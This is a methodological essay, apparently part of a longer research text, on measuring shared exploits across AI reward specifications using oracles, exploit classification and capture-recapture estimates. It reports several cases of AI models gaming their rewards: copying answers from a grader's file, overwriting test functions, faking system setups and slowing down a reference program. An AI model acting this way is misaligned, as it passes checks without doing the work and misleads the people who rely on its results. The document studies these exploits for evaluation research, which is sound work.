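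*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) avoids this confusion by recording correctness and misconduct separately. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract identifiers from a log but copied them from a file meant for the grader. The benchmark counts this run as both correct and an exploit. A study of overlap could use the correctness label, and a study of honesty could use the exploit label.

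### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

EvilGenie allows a rough comparison between natural and planted flaws. Nine of its problems had natural flaws, such as tests that reject valid answers. On these, GPT-5 hacked four times and Claude Sonnet 4 three times. Gabor and colleagues compare this with ImpossibleBench, whose makers altered the tests so that no honest program could pass. The rates there were around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an answer that is also valid than one that is plainly wrong. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a rate measured on planted flaws can't be assumed to hold for natural ones.

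Natural exploits can also be harder to recognize than planted ones. In *Steering RL Training*, a model learned to overwrite the function that tested its code and did so 79% of the time. Overwriting a test function leaves obvious evidence, whereas the wrong programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* look like honest attempts. On the task that most persistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that models are better at detecting hacks that leave structural traces, such as modified test files, than hacks that satisfy the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose. A judge's miss rate on planted hacks therefore probably understates its miss rate on natural ones.

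Collecting enough natural exploits to measure the difference is difficult. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a benchmark from records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and their hacks were of only a few types. The final set has 41 records with natural hacks and 128 into which a model inserted a hack. The best judge scored 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the exact commands involved. This is harder than deciding whether a record contains a hack, because a typical record has 264 commands and only one is part of the hack.

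### How oracle errors change the measured overlap

Suppose that two rewards fail independently on 5% of tasks each, and that the oracle wrongly fails both of them on the same 2%. If the oracle's errors are unrelated to the rewards' failures, the measured rates are:

- each reward: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%
- both together: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 2.2%

Independence predicts a joint rate of 0.069² = 0.48%, so the overlap ratio is about 4.7 when it should be 1. The distortion is worse for rewards that fail less often. If each reward failed on 1% of tasks, the same oracle error would produce a ratio of about 23.

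Faulty tests cause this kind of error. In one EvilGenie problem, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer. For one input, at least 10¹⁸ pairs are correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). If that test were the oracle, almost every honest program would fail it, and the failures would look like a shared mistake.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how common such errors can be. During training, 2,821 programs passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a larger set of extra tests. An audit under written rules confirmed that only 47.57% of them were wrong. Most of the others failed because of an extra test that rejected correct code, an invalid input, a difference in convention or a resource limit. Using the extra tests as an oracle without this audit would have roughly doubled the number of programs counted as failures. Because a faulty test rejects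 similar programs every time, many of the false failures would also coincide.

An oracle can also hide overlap. In the running example, two rewards each fail on 100 of 1,000 tasks and fail together on 40. If 30 of the joint failures involve an exploit the oracle doesn't detect, the measured counts are 70 failures for each reward and 10 joint failures. The overlap ratio falls from 4 to about 2.

Random errors that affect each reward separately also make the rewards look less dependent. If the oracle misses a real failure with probability m and reports a false one with probability f, these errors multiply the covariance between the two failure records by (1 − m − f)². With m = 20% and f = 5%, the running example would have, on average, 125 recorded failures for each reward and 32.5 for both.

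| True pattern | Oracle error | Overlap ratio, true → measured | Phi, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each, independent | Wrongly fails both on the same 2% of tasks | 1 → 4.7 | 0 → 0.28 |
| 10% each, 4% together | Misses three-quarters of the joint failures | 4 → 2.0 | 0.33 → 0.08 |
| 10% each, 4% together | Separate random errors: 20% missed, 5% false alarms | 4 → 2.1 | 0.33 → 0.15 |

Random misses alone would leave the overlap ratio at 4, because they reduce the observed and expected joint rates by the same factor, but phi would still fall to 0.26. In this example, the false alarms halve the ratio.

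### Limiting and correcting the errors

Labellers should not know which reward produced a policy or whether another policy failed on the same task. Otherwise, someone who has just seen one policy block the ramps may look harder for the same exploit in the next. It also helps to give the two policies for a task to different labellers, so that one person's misunderstanding of the task affects only one of the two labels. A misleading task description could still confuse both labellers.

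A second oracle of a different kind can catch errors that come from the first one's method. Suppose held-out tests and human reviewers each wrongly fail both rewards on 2% of tasks, independently of each other. Counting a failure only when both oracles report it reduces false joint failures to 0.04% of tasks and the overlap ratio from 4.7 to about 1.1. However, it also excludes any real failure that either oracle misses.

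The two oracles may share errors, as the three reference graders used by Mahmoud and colleagues appeared to, so sending only disagreements to a human is risky. Li and colleagues did this when checking their inserted hacks. Two models audited the examples, and humans annotated those on which the models disagreed. If both models accepted a bad example, nobody would have corrected it. Having a human also check a random sample of the agreements would show how often that happens.

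An audited random sample can also correct the counts. With 10,000 tasks and the 2% error from the first example, the oracle would report about 224 joint failures. If an expert checked a random 100 of them and confirmed 11, the estimated true number would be 224 × 0.11 ≈ 25, which is what independence predicts. The audit must also cover tasks with one reported failure or none, because the failures the oracle missed are among them. For each task, it should record the correct verdict on both rewards, because separate error rates for the two rewards would not show whether the oracle's errors coincide.

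Ruling out missed failures takes a large sample. Thaman audited 50 runs that an automated system had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of 50, almost 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is a large share given that the benchmark's measured exploit rates range from 0% to 13.9%.

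Experts make mistakes too. In an early check for *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, further evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Labellers therefore need an "undecided" option, particularly when the task description supports more than one reading. The analyst can then calculate the overlap twice, first excluding the undecided tasks and then counting them as failures. In the 5% example, if labellers marked the disputed 2% of tasks as undecided, the ratio would be 1 in the first calculation and 4.7 in the second. A range that wide would mean the conclusion depends almost entirely on how to read those few tasks.

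Researchers should also report the overlap separately under each oracle, along with the tasks on which the oracles disagree. Labelling rules may need to change as difficult cases come up, and each change can alter the result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of confirmed wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the auditors found more faults in the tests. Publishing all three figures lets readers see how much the final one depends on the rules.

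## Deciding when two exploits are the same failure

To say that two rewards share an exploit, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when two exploits are the same. The rule groups exploits into exploit classes, each of which counts as one failure, and different rules can give very different counts from the same data.

### Four rules applied to a cleaning robot

Suppose two specifiers write rewards for a cleaning robot. Reward A gives points for every gram of dirt collected. Reward B gives points for every floor tile that a ceiling camera records changing from dirty to clean, and subtracts points if the robot opens its dustbin away from its dock. The policy trained on A tips its bin onto the floor and vacuums the same dirt again. The policy trained on B can't gain points that way, so it knocks over potted plants and cleans up the soil. In homes without plants, it cleans properly.

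| Rule | Two exploits are the same if | Answer for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Same case | Both policies fail on the same task | Yes in homes with plants, no in other homes |
| Same behaviour | Both policies do the same thing | No if the description mentions bins and plants, yes if it is "makes a mess and cleans it up" |
| Same flaw | Both come from the same mistake in the specification | Yes, since both rewards pay for removing dirt that the robot spread |
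| Same repair | One correction closes both | No for a penalty on opening the bin, yes for a charge on all dirt the robot spreads |

The same-case rule needs only the oracle's verdicts. The other three also depend on how someone describes the behaviour, the flaw or the repair.

### Programming errors that separate the rules

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in their 27 programs, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. Those figures also depend on their rule of counting two faults when a programmer made the same mistake in two similar launch conditions. Under that rule, the circle mistake in the coding-agent experiment would count twice in any program that contained it in both circle conditions.

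One shared fault in the 1986 programs arose in comparing angles with limited precision, where four programmers compared the cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but near 0° and 180° a small change in the angle barely changes its cosine, so the programs got borderline cases wrong. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program in a million inputs, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it. The same-flaw rule treats this as one failure shared by four programs, while under the same-case rule at least 88% of each program's cosine failures were its own. Even so, eight is more than 30 times the number of coincident failures expected under independence, which is at most 0.25.

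Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Phi is 0.40 for these failures. The first program therefore can't catch any of the second's failures from this fault, but the second is right on 84% of the inputs where the first is wrong.

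Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, studied the 20 programs from NASA's project, which estimated acceleration from sensors that could be faulty. They distinguished a programmer's misconception from the faulty code it produced, and traced which inputs made each piece of faulty code fail. Some of their results were more extreme than those from 1986:

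| Shared mistake | Failures in each program | Coincident failures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing cosines (1986, four programs) | 71 to 206 | 8 |
| Forgetting a straight-line case (1986, two programs) | 231 and 37 | 37 |
| Not resetting the acceleration estimate after a system failure (NASA, two programs) | 41,528 and 2,197 | 0 |
| Not handling four failed sensor comparisons at once (NASA, two of five programs) | 181 and 181 | 181 |

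Walker and Caglayan also list 14 pairs of programs whose correlated failures they attribute to related misconceptions, and 17 pairs in which unrelated errors caused coincident failures. Several of the unrelated errors took effect when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted tolerance was small, so these inputs were difficult in more than one way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in the 1986 programs (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990). Removing every shared misconception would therefore still leave some coincident failures.

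The same-case rule also gives more weight to mistakes that affect more inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps the inputs around two faults in the 1986 programs. Both faults affected solid regions, but one map used steps of 0.2 and the other needed steps of 0.000001. Random testing would hit the larger region far more often, although each region comes from a single fault.

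The same-flaw rule has a different weakness, because people can describe one flaw in several ways. In the coding-agent experiment, some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an angle comparison with one that is equivalent only in exact arithmetic. This closely resembles the cosine fault, but Ron and colleagues attribute the Gemini fault to an ambiguous specification, while Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on the programmers' poor understanding of numerical analysis.

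### What fuzzing research found about grouping crashes

Fuzzing, which tests software with many generated inputs, often produces thousands of crashes from a few bugs, so researchers have spent years looking for ways to group the crashes. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of a US government competition for automated security systems, describes one system that produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability.

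One common method, stack hashing, records which functions were running when the program crashed and groups crashes whose most recent few functions match. Another method compares coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran, and treats a crash as new if the program took a step that no earlier crash included or skipped one that every earlier crash included.

Klees and colleagues, in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), tested stack hashing and the coverage method against known bugs. They took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a program that decodes C++ names, and ran them on 812 versions to find which fix stopped each crash. The fixes addressed nine bugs, but stack hashing produced 595 groups and the coverage method produced 57,044.

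Stack hashing both split one bug into several groups (over-splitting) and put different bugs into the same group (over-merging). It gave one bug 362 hashes, and about 16% of all hashes matched more than one bug. The rarest bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared a hash with other bugs, so keeping one crash per hash would have discarded it.

The choice of unit also affected the result of a comparison between two fuzzers. One found significantly more "unique" crashes than the other, but the difference in the number of bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

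Symptoms are a poor guide to causes partly because programs often crash far from the faulty code. In *RootSink* (2026), a collection of reproducible crashes, the crashing function was the one that needed repair in only 37% of 208 tested cases.

In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) compared four methods of grouping crashes on 14 programs with known bugs. For one program with eight bugs, the methods produced 825, 22, 4 and 1 groups. They scored each method on purity, which falls when groups mix different bugs, and inverse purity, which falls when a bug is spread over several groups. The method that produced a single group scored 100% for inverse purity. Its purity was still 79% because most of the crashes came from one bug. A score that weights every crash equally can therefore be fairly high even when a method puts all eight bugs in one group.

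Counting different exploits as the same failure usually makes two reward specifications look more alike. Counting one exploit as several can raise or lower the measured overlap. Suppose two rewards have ten exploits between them and share one, so the overlap is 10%. If a researcher splits the shared exploit into 11 variants, all found under both rewards, the overlap becomes 11 out of 20, or 55%. If the researcher gives the shared exploit a different name under each reward, the overlap falls to zero.

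### Ten exploits at three levels of detail

Suppose that further searches turn up five exploits of each cleaning reward:

| Type of behaviour | Exploits of reward A | Exploits of reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a mess and cleans it up | Tips its bin onto carpet; tips its bin onto tiles; knocks over a plant | Knocks over a plant; shakes crumbs off a tablecloth |
| Collects things that aren't dirt | Vacuums up cat litter; vacuums up sugar | None |
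| Hides dirt | None | Pushes dirt under a rug; covers a stain with a cushion; smears a spill until the camera can't see it |

At the finest level, each distinct behaviour is a class, and the only exploit the rewards share is knocking over a plant. At the middle level, each row is a class. At the coarsest level, each flaw is a class. In the first row, the flaw is that the reward doesn't penalize new dirt. The other two rows share a different flaw, which is that a sensor registers cleaning that hasn't happened.

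To calculate an overlap ratio, the researcher also needs to know how many classes neither reward has. Suppose that, with exploits of other specifiers' rewards included, there are 40 known classes when exploits are sorted by behaviour, ten when sorted by type and four when sorted by flaw. If A has a of the N known classes and B has b, we would expect them to share ab/N classes if they were independent.

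| Level | Classes (A, B) | Shared | Share of the pair's classes | Expected by chance | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact behaviour | 5, 5 | 1 | 11% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Type of behaviour | 2, 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Flaw | 2, 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The share of classes in common rises from 11% to 100% without any change in what the robots did. The overlap ratio changes much less, because broad classes also coincide more often by chance. None of the three ratios is good evidence of dependence, because independent rewards with the same numbers of classes would share at least as many classes 51%, 38% and 17% of the time.

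Real collections leave as much room for choice in how to count exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 runs in which AI agents exploited the tests for 331 computer tasks, sorted into 11 overlapping categories. The collection has 3,632, 331 or 11 exploits, depending on whether we count runs, tasks or categories. The largest category, programs that pass the tests without doing any real work, covers 62% of the runs, so two runs picked at random would both belong to it 38% of the time.

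### The repair test

The cxxfilt study used a repair rule to identify its known bugs. Klees and colleagues treat two crashes as the same bug if one suitably minimal fix stops both. Automated repair systems routinely apply this rule. *PatchIsland* (2026) reruns each new crash against the patches it has already written and discards the crash as a duplicate if one of them stops it. Four of the seven finalists in the competition that Zhang and colleagues reviewed looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash.

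Those crashes all occur in one program, whereas the exploits of two rewards belong to two specifications. A researcher can get around this by writing each repair as a penalty calculated from the record of the robot's behaviour, since either reward can include such a penalty. The test would go as follows:

1. One person writes the narrowest penalty that closes A's exploit without seeing B's. Another person does the same for B's exploit.
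2. The researcher adds A's penalty to reward B, then rescores B's exploit and a run that does the job properly. The penalty closes the exploit if the proper run now scores higher.
3. The researcher repeats this with B's penalty and reward A.
4. The researcher retrains a policy on each repaired reward, in case it finds a slight variation of the old exploit.

Two exploits are the same failure under this rule if each penalty closes both. If only one of the penalties closes both, one exploit may be a special case of the other, and the study should report that case separately.

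The cleaning robot's two exploits are different, because a penalty for opening the bin has no effect on knocking over plants, and a penalty for knocking over plants has no effect on tipping the bin. But retraining on A with the bin penalty would probably produce a robot that knocks over plants, because soil also counts as dirt under A. This would show that A also allows B's exploit, and that the robot had tipped the bin only because doing so earned more reward.

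The repairs need to be narrow because a broad one makes different failures look the same. Replacing both rewards with a human inspection of the home, for example, might stop all ten exploits at once. Klees and colleagues had a similar problem with one software update, which they split into five separate fixes. They also left four crashes unclassified because they could not explain why the change that stopped each one worked.

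### Getting consistent classifications

Researchers should write down their rule for grouping exploits before they see any. The rule should state how detailed the classes are, give borderline examples and say what happens when an exploit fits two classes. Thaman's benchmark, for instance, assigns primary and secondary categories and exempts harmless exploration such as listing the files in a folder.

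Two raters then apply the rule separately, without knowing which reward each exploit came from. Percentage agreement overstates their consistency because most pairs of exploits are obviously different. Suppose each rater calls ten of 100 pairs the same, and six of those pairs are chosen by both. The raters agree on 92 pairs overall, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency, is 0.56, only moderate agreement. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which uses two AI models to judge whether runs contain reward hacking, reports kappa separately for each type of task, agent and prompt. A similar breakdown by exploit type would show where the rule is unclear.

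High agreement doesn't make the classes correct, because both raters may merge too much in the same way. Even carefully labelled collections contain labelling errors. Herter and colleagues used a benchmark with 61 bug labels, which fell to 54 after they removed an ambiguous label and merged labels that shared a cause.

It therefore makes sense to report results at two or more levels of detail. Some fuzzing tools store both a major and a minor hash for every crash, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes. Publishing a description of every exploit also lets readers regroup them. Similarly, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden edit to a test as a hack, but also publishes whether each resulting program was correct. Regrouping is harder when only broad labels are available. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines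 eleven datasets, had to fit one dataset's 54 subcategories into a common scheme.

### Choosing a rule

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| How often do policies trained separately on A and B fail on the same task? | Same case |
| Can a policy exploit a combination of A and B? | Same behaviour |
| Do specifiers with a shared background make the same mistakes? | Same flaw |
| How many corrections do the rewards need? | Same repair |

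To find out whether combining the rewards would prevent an exploit, the researcher should score each exploit under both rewards instead of only comparing the two policies. Tipping the bin increases only reward A, but knocking over plants increases both rewards, so a policy trained on their sum could still learn to knock over plants. Comparing the two original policies would have missed this because they never did the same thing.

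Research on shared backgrounds relies on the rule that requires the most judgement. Raters who expect similar specifiers to make similar mistakes may describe those specifiers' flaws in similar words, so hiding the specifiers' identities from raters is most important in this research. The same-case count is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's description, but it can differ from the raters' count even when the raters are right, as happened with the NASA programs.

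## Counting exploits found by separate searchers

A list of known exploits depends on who searched as well as on the reward. If two searchers attack different rewards and report the same exploit, the rewards may share a flaw, or the searchers may search in similar ways. To distinguish these explanations, both searchers must attack both rewards.

### Crossing searchers with rewards

Take the cleaning robot again, with reward A paying for dirt collected and reward B for tiles that change from dirty to clean. Two searchers each attack both rewards. The researcher then replays every exploit, which means scoring the recorded behaviour under both rewards:

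| Exploit | Who found it in A | Who found it in B | Works under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips out its bin and vacuums the dirt again | Both searchers | Neither | A only |
| Vacuums up sugar | Searcher 2 | Neither | A only |
| Knocks over a plant | Searcher 1 | Searcher 2 | A and B |
| Pushes dirt under a rug | Neither | Both searchers | B only |

The searchers found three exploits in A between them, but only one in common. This compares the searchers, while the last column compares the rewards, which share one exploit out of four.

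If searcher 1 had attacked only A and searcher 2 only B, both lists would have included the plant. If the searchers had swapped assignments, the lists would have had nothing in common, even though the rewards had not changed.

Replaying also reveals shared exploits that only one of the searches found. Suppose a searcher has a 40% chance of finding a given exploit in each reward that contains it. An exploit that works under both rewards will appear on both of the searcher's lists only 16% of the time. It will appear on at least one list 64% of the time, which is enough for replay to identify it as shared.

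### Estimating how many exploits exist

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a later catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for exploits. Suppose two searchers attack the same reward. Searcher 1 finds 20 exploits and searcher 2 finds 15, with six in common. Searcher 1 has therefore found 40% of searcher 2's exploits. If those 15 are a fair sample, searcher 1 has found about 40% of all the exploits, so the total is about 20 / 0.4 = 50. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

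N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of exploits each searcher found, and m is the number both found. Together the searchers have found 29 different exploits, so an estimated 21 remain.

Such a small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is less biased in small samples and gives 47, with a standard error of about 10. The true number could easily be 30 or 65.

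The method assumes that:

- the reward stays the same during both searches;
- the searchers don't influence each other;
- at least one searcher is equally likely to find every exploit;
- every reported exploit is real, and the researcher correctly recognizes which ones match.

Matching errors have a large effect on the estimate. If the researcher misses two of the six matches, it rises from 50 to 75. The estimate also rises when the searchers have different specialties. If one reads the reward's code and the other only trains policies, they may find few of the same exploits even when together they have found nearly all of them.

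### Exploits that are easier to find

Some exploits are usually much more obvious than others, which pushes the estimate down. Suppose a reward has 20 obvious exploits and 80 obscure ones, and each searcher finds 70% of the obvious ones and 5% of the obscure ones, for a total of 14 + 4 = 18. On average, two searchers share 14 × 14 / 20 = 9.8 obvious exploits and 4 × 4 / 80 = 0.2 obscure ones, or 10 in total. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then 18 × 18 / 10 ≈ 32, less than a third of the true 100.

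This is the Eckhardt–Lee effect with searchers in place of specifiers. The two searchers work independently, but they find ten exploits in common instead of the 3.2 expected if all 100 were equally easy to find.

With more searchers, an analyst can use estimators that allow for unequal difficulty. These rely on the exploits that only one or two searchers found, because they are the most similar to the ones that nobody found. Let S be the number of different exploits that k searchers found, f₁ the number that exactly one searcher found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Two common estimators are:

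- jackknife: S + f₁(k − 1)/k
- Chao: S + f₁²(k − 1)/(2k f₂)

In the example, five searchers would find about 38 exploits, with f₁ ≈ 17 and f₂ ≈ 4.4:

| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Lincoln–Petersen, two searchers | 32 |
| Jackknife, five searchers | 52 |
| Chao, five searchers | 64 |
| True number | 100 |

Both of the newer estimates are better but still too low. Chao's formula is best read as a lower bound.

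Evidence from software inspection, in which several people separately read the same document for defects, supports the same conclusion. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and estimates could be substantially too low. The paper recommended the jackknife estimator.

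### How often researchers rediscover a vulnerability

Computer security has the best data on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, in four software projects. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

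Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years. As Ablon explained in a presentation of the study, they divided the period into intervals and calculated what percentage of the group's secret vulnerabilities other people had found and disclosed by the end of each one. They then took the median. The results were much lower:

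| | Chrome (Herr) | Android (Herr) | Private collection (Ablon and Bogart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 9.5% | 20.2% | 0.87% |
| One year | 10.2% | 21.9% | 5.7% |

Over the full 14 years, the private group's rate was 40%.

Much of the difference comes from whom the studies compared. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties that reported a vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart counted only matches between one private group and the public. Healey of Columbia University objected that their method leaves out vulnerabilities that other governments and criminals found and kept secret (The Intercept, 2017).

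The vulnerabilities were different too. Herr and colleagues point out that the private collection represents what an intelligence agency might use, while people report all sorts of bugs to vendors. Bugs that are harder to find should be rediscovered less often. At Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay people to report vulnerabilities, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe bugs and 28.1% for the next tier. These rates fit that expectation if more severe bugs are harder to find.

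The observation periods also differ. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscoveries only until a vulnerability's repair became public, because few people report it afterward. For open-source projects, that period could be as short as seven days. The use of medians also matters, because a steady rate of 0.87% every 90 days would add up to only about 3.5% a year, not 5.7%. The quarterly median probably doesn't reflect occasional bursts of disclosures.

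A rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are looking. If each of ten other researchers has a 1% chance of finding a vulnerability, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 25 researchers, it is 22%. So Android's higher rate doesn't show that any two Android researchers are more alike than two Chrome researchers. To measure how alike researchers are, a study has to record what each one found.

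The count also has to record who made each report. Herr and colleagues originally counted some duplicates by mistake that came from a single person or from Google's automated testing system. Correcting the data lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. Records can also miss rediscoveries. Two teams found the Heartbleed vulnerability within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

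### Three models searching 1,860 tasks

The largest search for exploits in AI rewards covers tasks that agents do on a computer's command line, where automated tests provide the reward. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report an audit of 1,860 such tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass the tests without doing the work or seeing the tests' code. A judge model, with some human checking, confirmed the 3,632 exploit runs that make up *Terminal Wrench*. Zeng and colleagues count 409 of the tasks (22%) as exploited. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits. In one task, the agents found three ways to fake the same system setup.

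Earlier reports of the audit give the same number of confirmed runs but fewer tasks. Bercovich and colleagues count 331 tasks, and Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) count 323 in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. The rise from 323 to 409 comes entirely from one family of benchmarks. Since the number of confirmed runs didn't change, the increase probably reflects a different way of counting tasks.

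The figure of 409 pools the three models, so it doesn't show how many tasks two or more of them exploited. Bercovich and colleagues do give totals for each model from the audit's final stage:

| Model | Attempts | Exploited the tests | Solved the task honestly | Earned no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 61% | 9% | 30% |

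The models' search effort was unequal. Claude had almost 50% more attempts than GPT-5.4, but it solved the task honestly in 42% of them, despite instructions to look for a shortcut. Those attempts are weak evidence of whether it could have found an exploit.

An analyst could calculate the overlap from the published runs, but the audit's task selection would distort a comparison with chance. The final stage covered only the 395 tasks on which at least one attempt had already succeeded. For example, if two models independently exploit 100 of 1,000 tasks each, chance predicts ten in common. If they do have ten in common but the analyst drops the 810 tasks that neither exploited, the predicted overlap rises to 100 × 100 / 190 ≈ 53, and the models look far less alike than they are. A fair comparison needs the results for all 1,860 tasks.

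A later experiment by Zeng and colleagues at least puts limits on the overlap. Each model had three attempts at each of 102 tasks, again without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 5 exploited 89 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol exploited 70, so between 57 and 70 tasks were exploited by both. If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be about 61, which is inside that range, so the totals can't show whether the successes were related.

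### A fair search

A study that compares rewards has to give each of them the same chance of being exploited:

1. **Equal budgets.** Every searcher gets the same number of attempts and the same computing time for each reward, with equal access to its code and equal feedback.
2. **Separate searches.** Searchers don't see each other's results. A model starts each reward with no memory of the others. People can't forget what they have found, so the researcher varies the order in which they attack the rewards.
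3. **Complete logs.** The study keeps failed attempts and honest solutions as well as exploits. The audit did this, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the separate folder that holds them.
4. **Replay.** The researcher scores every confirmed exploit under all the rewards.

Access to the code can matter more than the choice of searcher. On the same 102 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 37% without seeing the tests and 95% when it could read them. If one reward is an open program and another is a model behind an online service, the program may appear to have more exploits only because searchers can read it.

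The logs also let the researcher draw a discovery curve, which plots the number of different exploits found against the number of attempts. These curves usually flatten. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, cites an argument that testing a large system quickly reaches diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs have been found. Two rewards are best compared at the same number of attempts, because more attempts usually uncover more exploits.

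The Good–Turing estimate of the curve's current slope is the number of exploits seen exactly once divided by the number of successful attempts. If 200 successful attempts have produced 30 different exploits, and ten of those have appeared only once, the chance that the next successful attempt will reveal a new exploit is about 10 / 200 = 5%.

A discovery curve may flatten only because one search method has stopped finding new exploits, even though another could still find more. Zhong and colleagues alternated between a model that attacked a set of tests and one that repaired them. Attackers that couldn't see the tests stopped finding exploits after two to five rounds, while those that could read them were still finding new ones after 14. The tests changed after each repair, so this isn't an ordinary discovery curve, but the difference between the two kinds of attacker is large.

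### Replaying exploits

Zhong and colleagues also provide a good model for replay. For a task that rewards fast programs, they collected 133 attacks based on known exploits, 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest solutions. They scored this fixed collection under successive versions of the tests. The original tests accepted 62% of the attacks based on known exploits, and the eighth-round version accepted none.

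That version also rejected every honest solution. After the researchers relaxed two overly strict checks, the tests accepted 98% of the honest solutions and still rejected every attack. A replay study therefore needs honest runs as well, since a reward that gives everything a low score will appear to have no exploits. An exploit works under another reward if it scores at least as well there as an honest run.

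Replay gives a separate result for each exploit, whereas normalized transfer averages over everything a policy does. But replay can miss exploits that would work after a small change. Zeng and colleagues moved the tests into a separate environment that agents couldn't tamper with, then had GPT-5.6-Sol attack them. It succeeded in 3.9% of attempts when given instructions for known exploits, which had been written for the old arrangement, and in 19.9% when given no instructions.

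It therefore makes sense to replay each exploit exactly under the other reward, then give a searcher a small, fixed budget to adapt it. A study should report the two results separately, because exact replay gives a minimum number of shared exploits, while adaptation may turn up a new exploit that only resembles the old one.

### When a search finds nothing

In another speed task, Zhong and colleagues found that a program could look fast by slowing down the reference program it was compared with. Attackers discovered this twice when they could read the tests, and never in 49 attempts without that access.

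Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 5.9% per attempt. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 49 attempts would miss the exploit 95% of the time, but training could still find it.

Even a much larger search only sets a limit on what searchers of the same kind can find. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two language models showed some ability to find one type of exploit only after fine-tuning. Access to the tests can matter just as much. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the 102 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol exploited 13 of them without seeing the tests and 63 when it could read them. So at least 50 of the 89 tasks it had not exploited without the tests were still exploitable.

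More attempts by the same model can also change the result. The audit had found exploits in 28 of 77 tasks that Zhong and colleagues later used. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the audit's three models, then made three further attempts at each task and passed the tests on 43 of them. Some of those passes may have been legitimate solutions, since a judge classified 10% of the successful attack runs in that experiment as legitimate.

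The share of planted exploits that a searcher finds is a rough measure of how thorough the search was. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds of loophole to 89 command-line tasks and records when an agent uses them. Suppose a searcher finds 24 of 40 planted exploits (60%) and 12 natural ones. If planted and natural exploits are equally easy to find, the reward has about 12 / 0.6 = 20 natural exploits. Natural exploits are often subtler, so the true number is probably higher. If the same searcher finds no exploits in another reward, the study should report the number of attempts, the searcher's access and the 60% detection rate, rather than record the reward as free of exploits.

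## Varying the background of the people or models who write rewards

When two rewards fail together more often than task difficulty explains, the specifiers' backgrounds may be responsible. A background has many parts, and each could cause shared errors in its own way. The traffic example suggests some possibilities:

| Part of the background | How it could lead specifiers to the same error | Can a researcher assign it at random? |
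|---|---|---|
| Education and profession | Traffic engineers learn to judge roads by average speed | No |
| Country and culture | People from places without busy on-ramps don't think of queues there | No |
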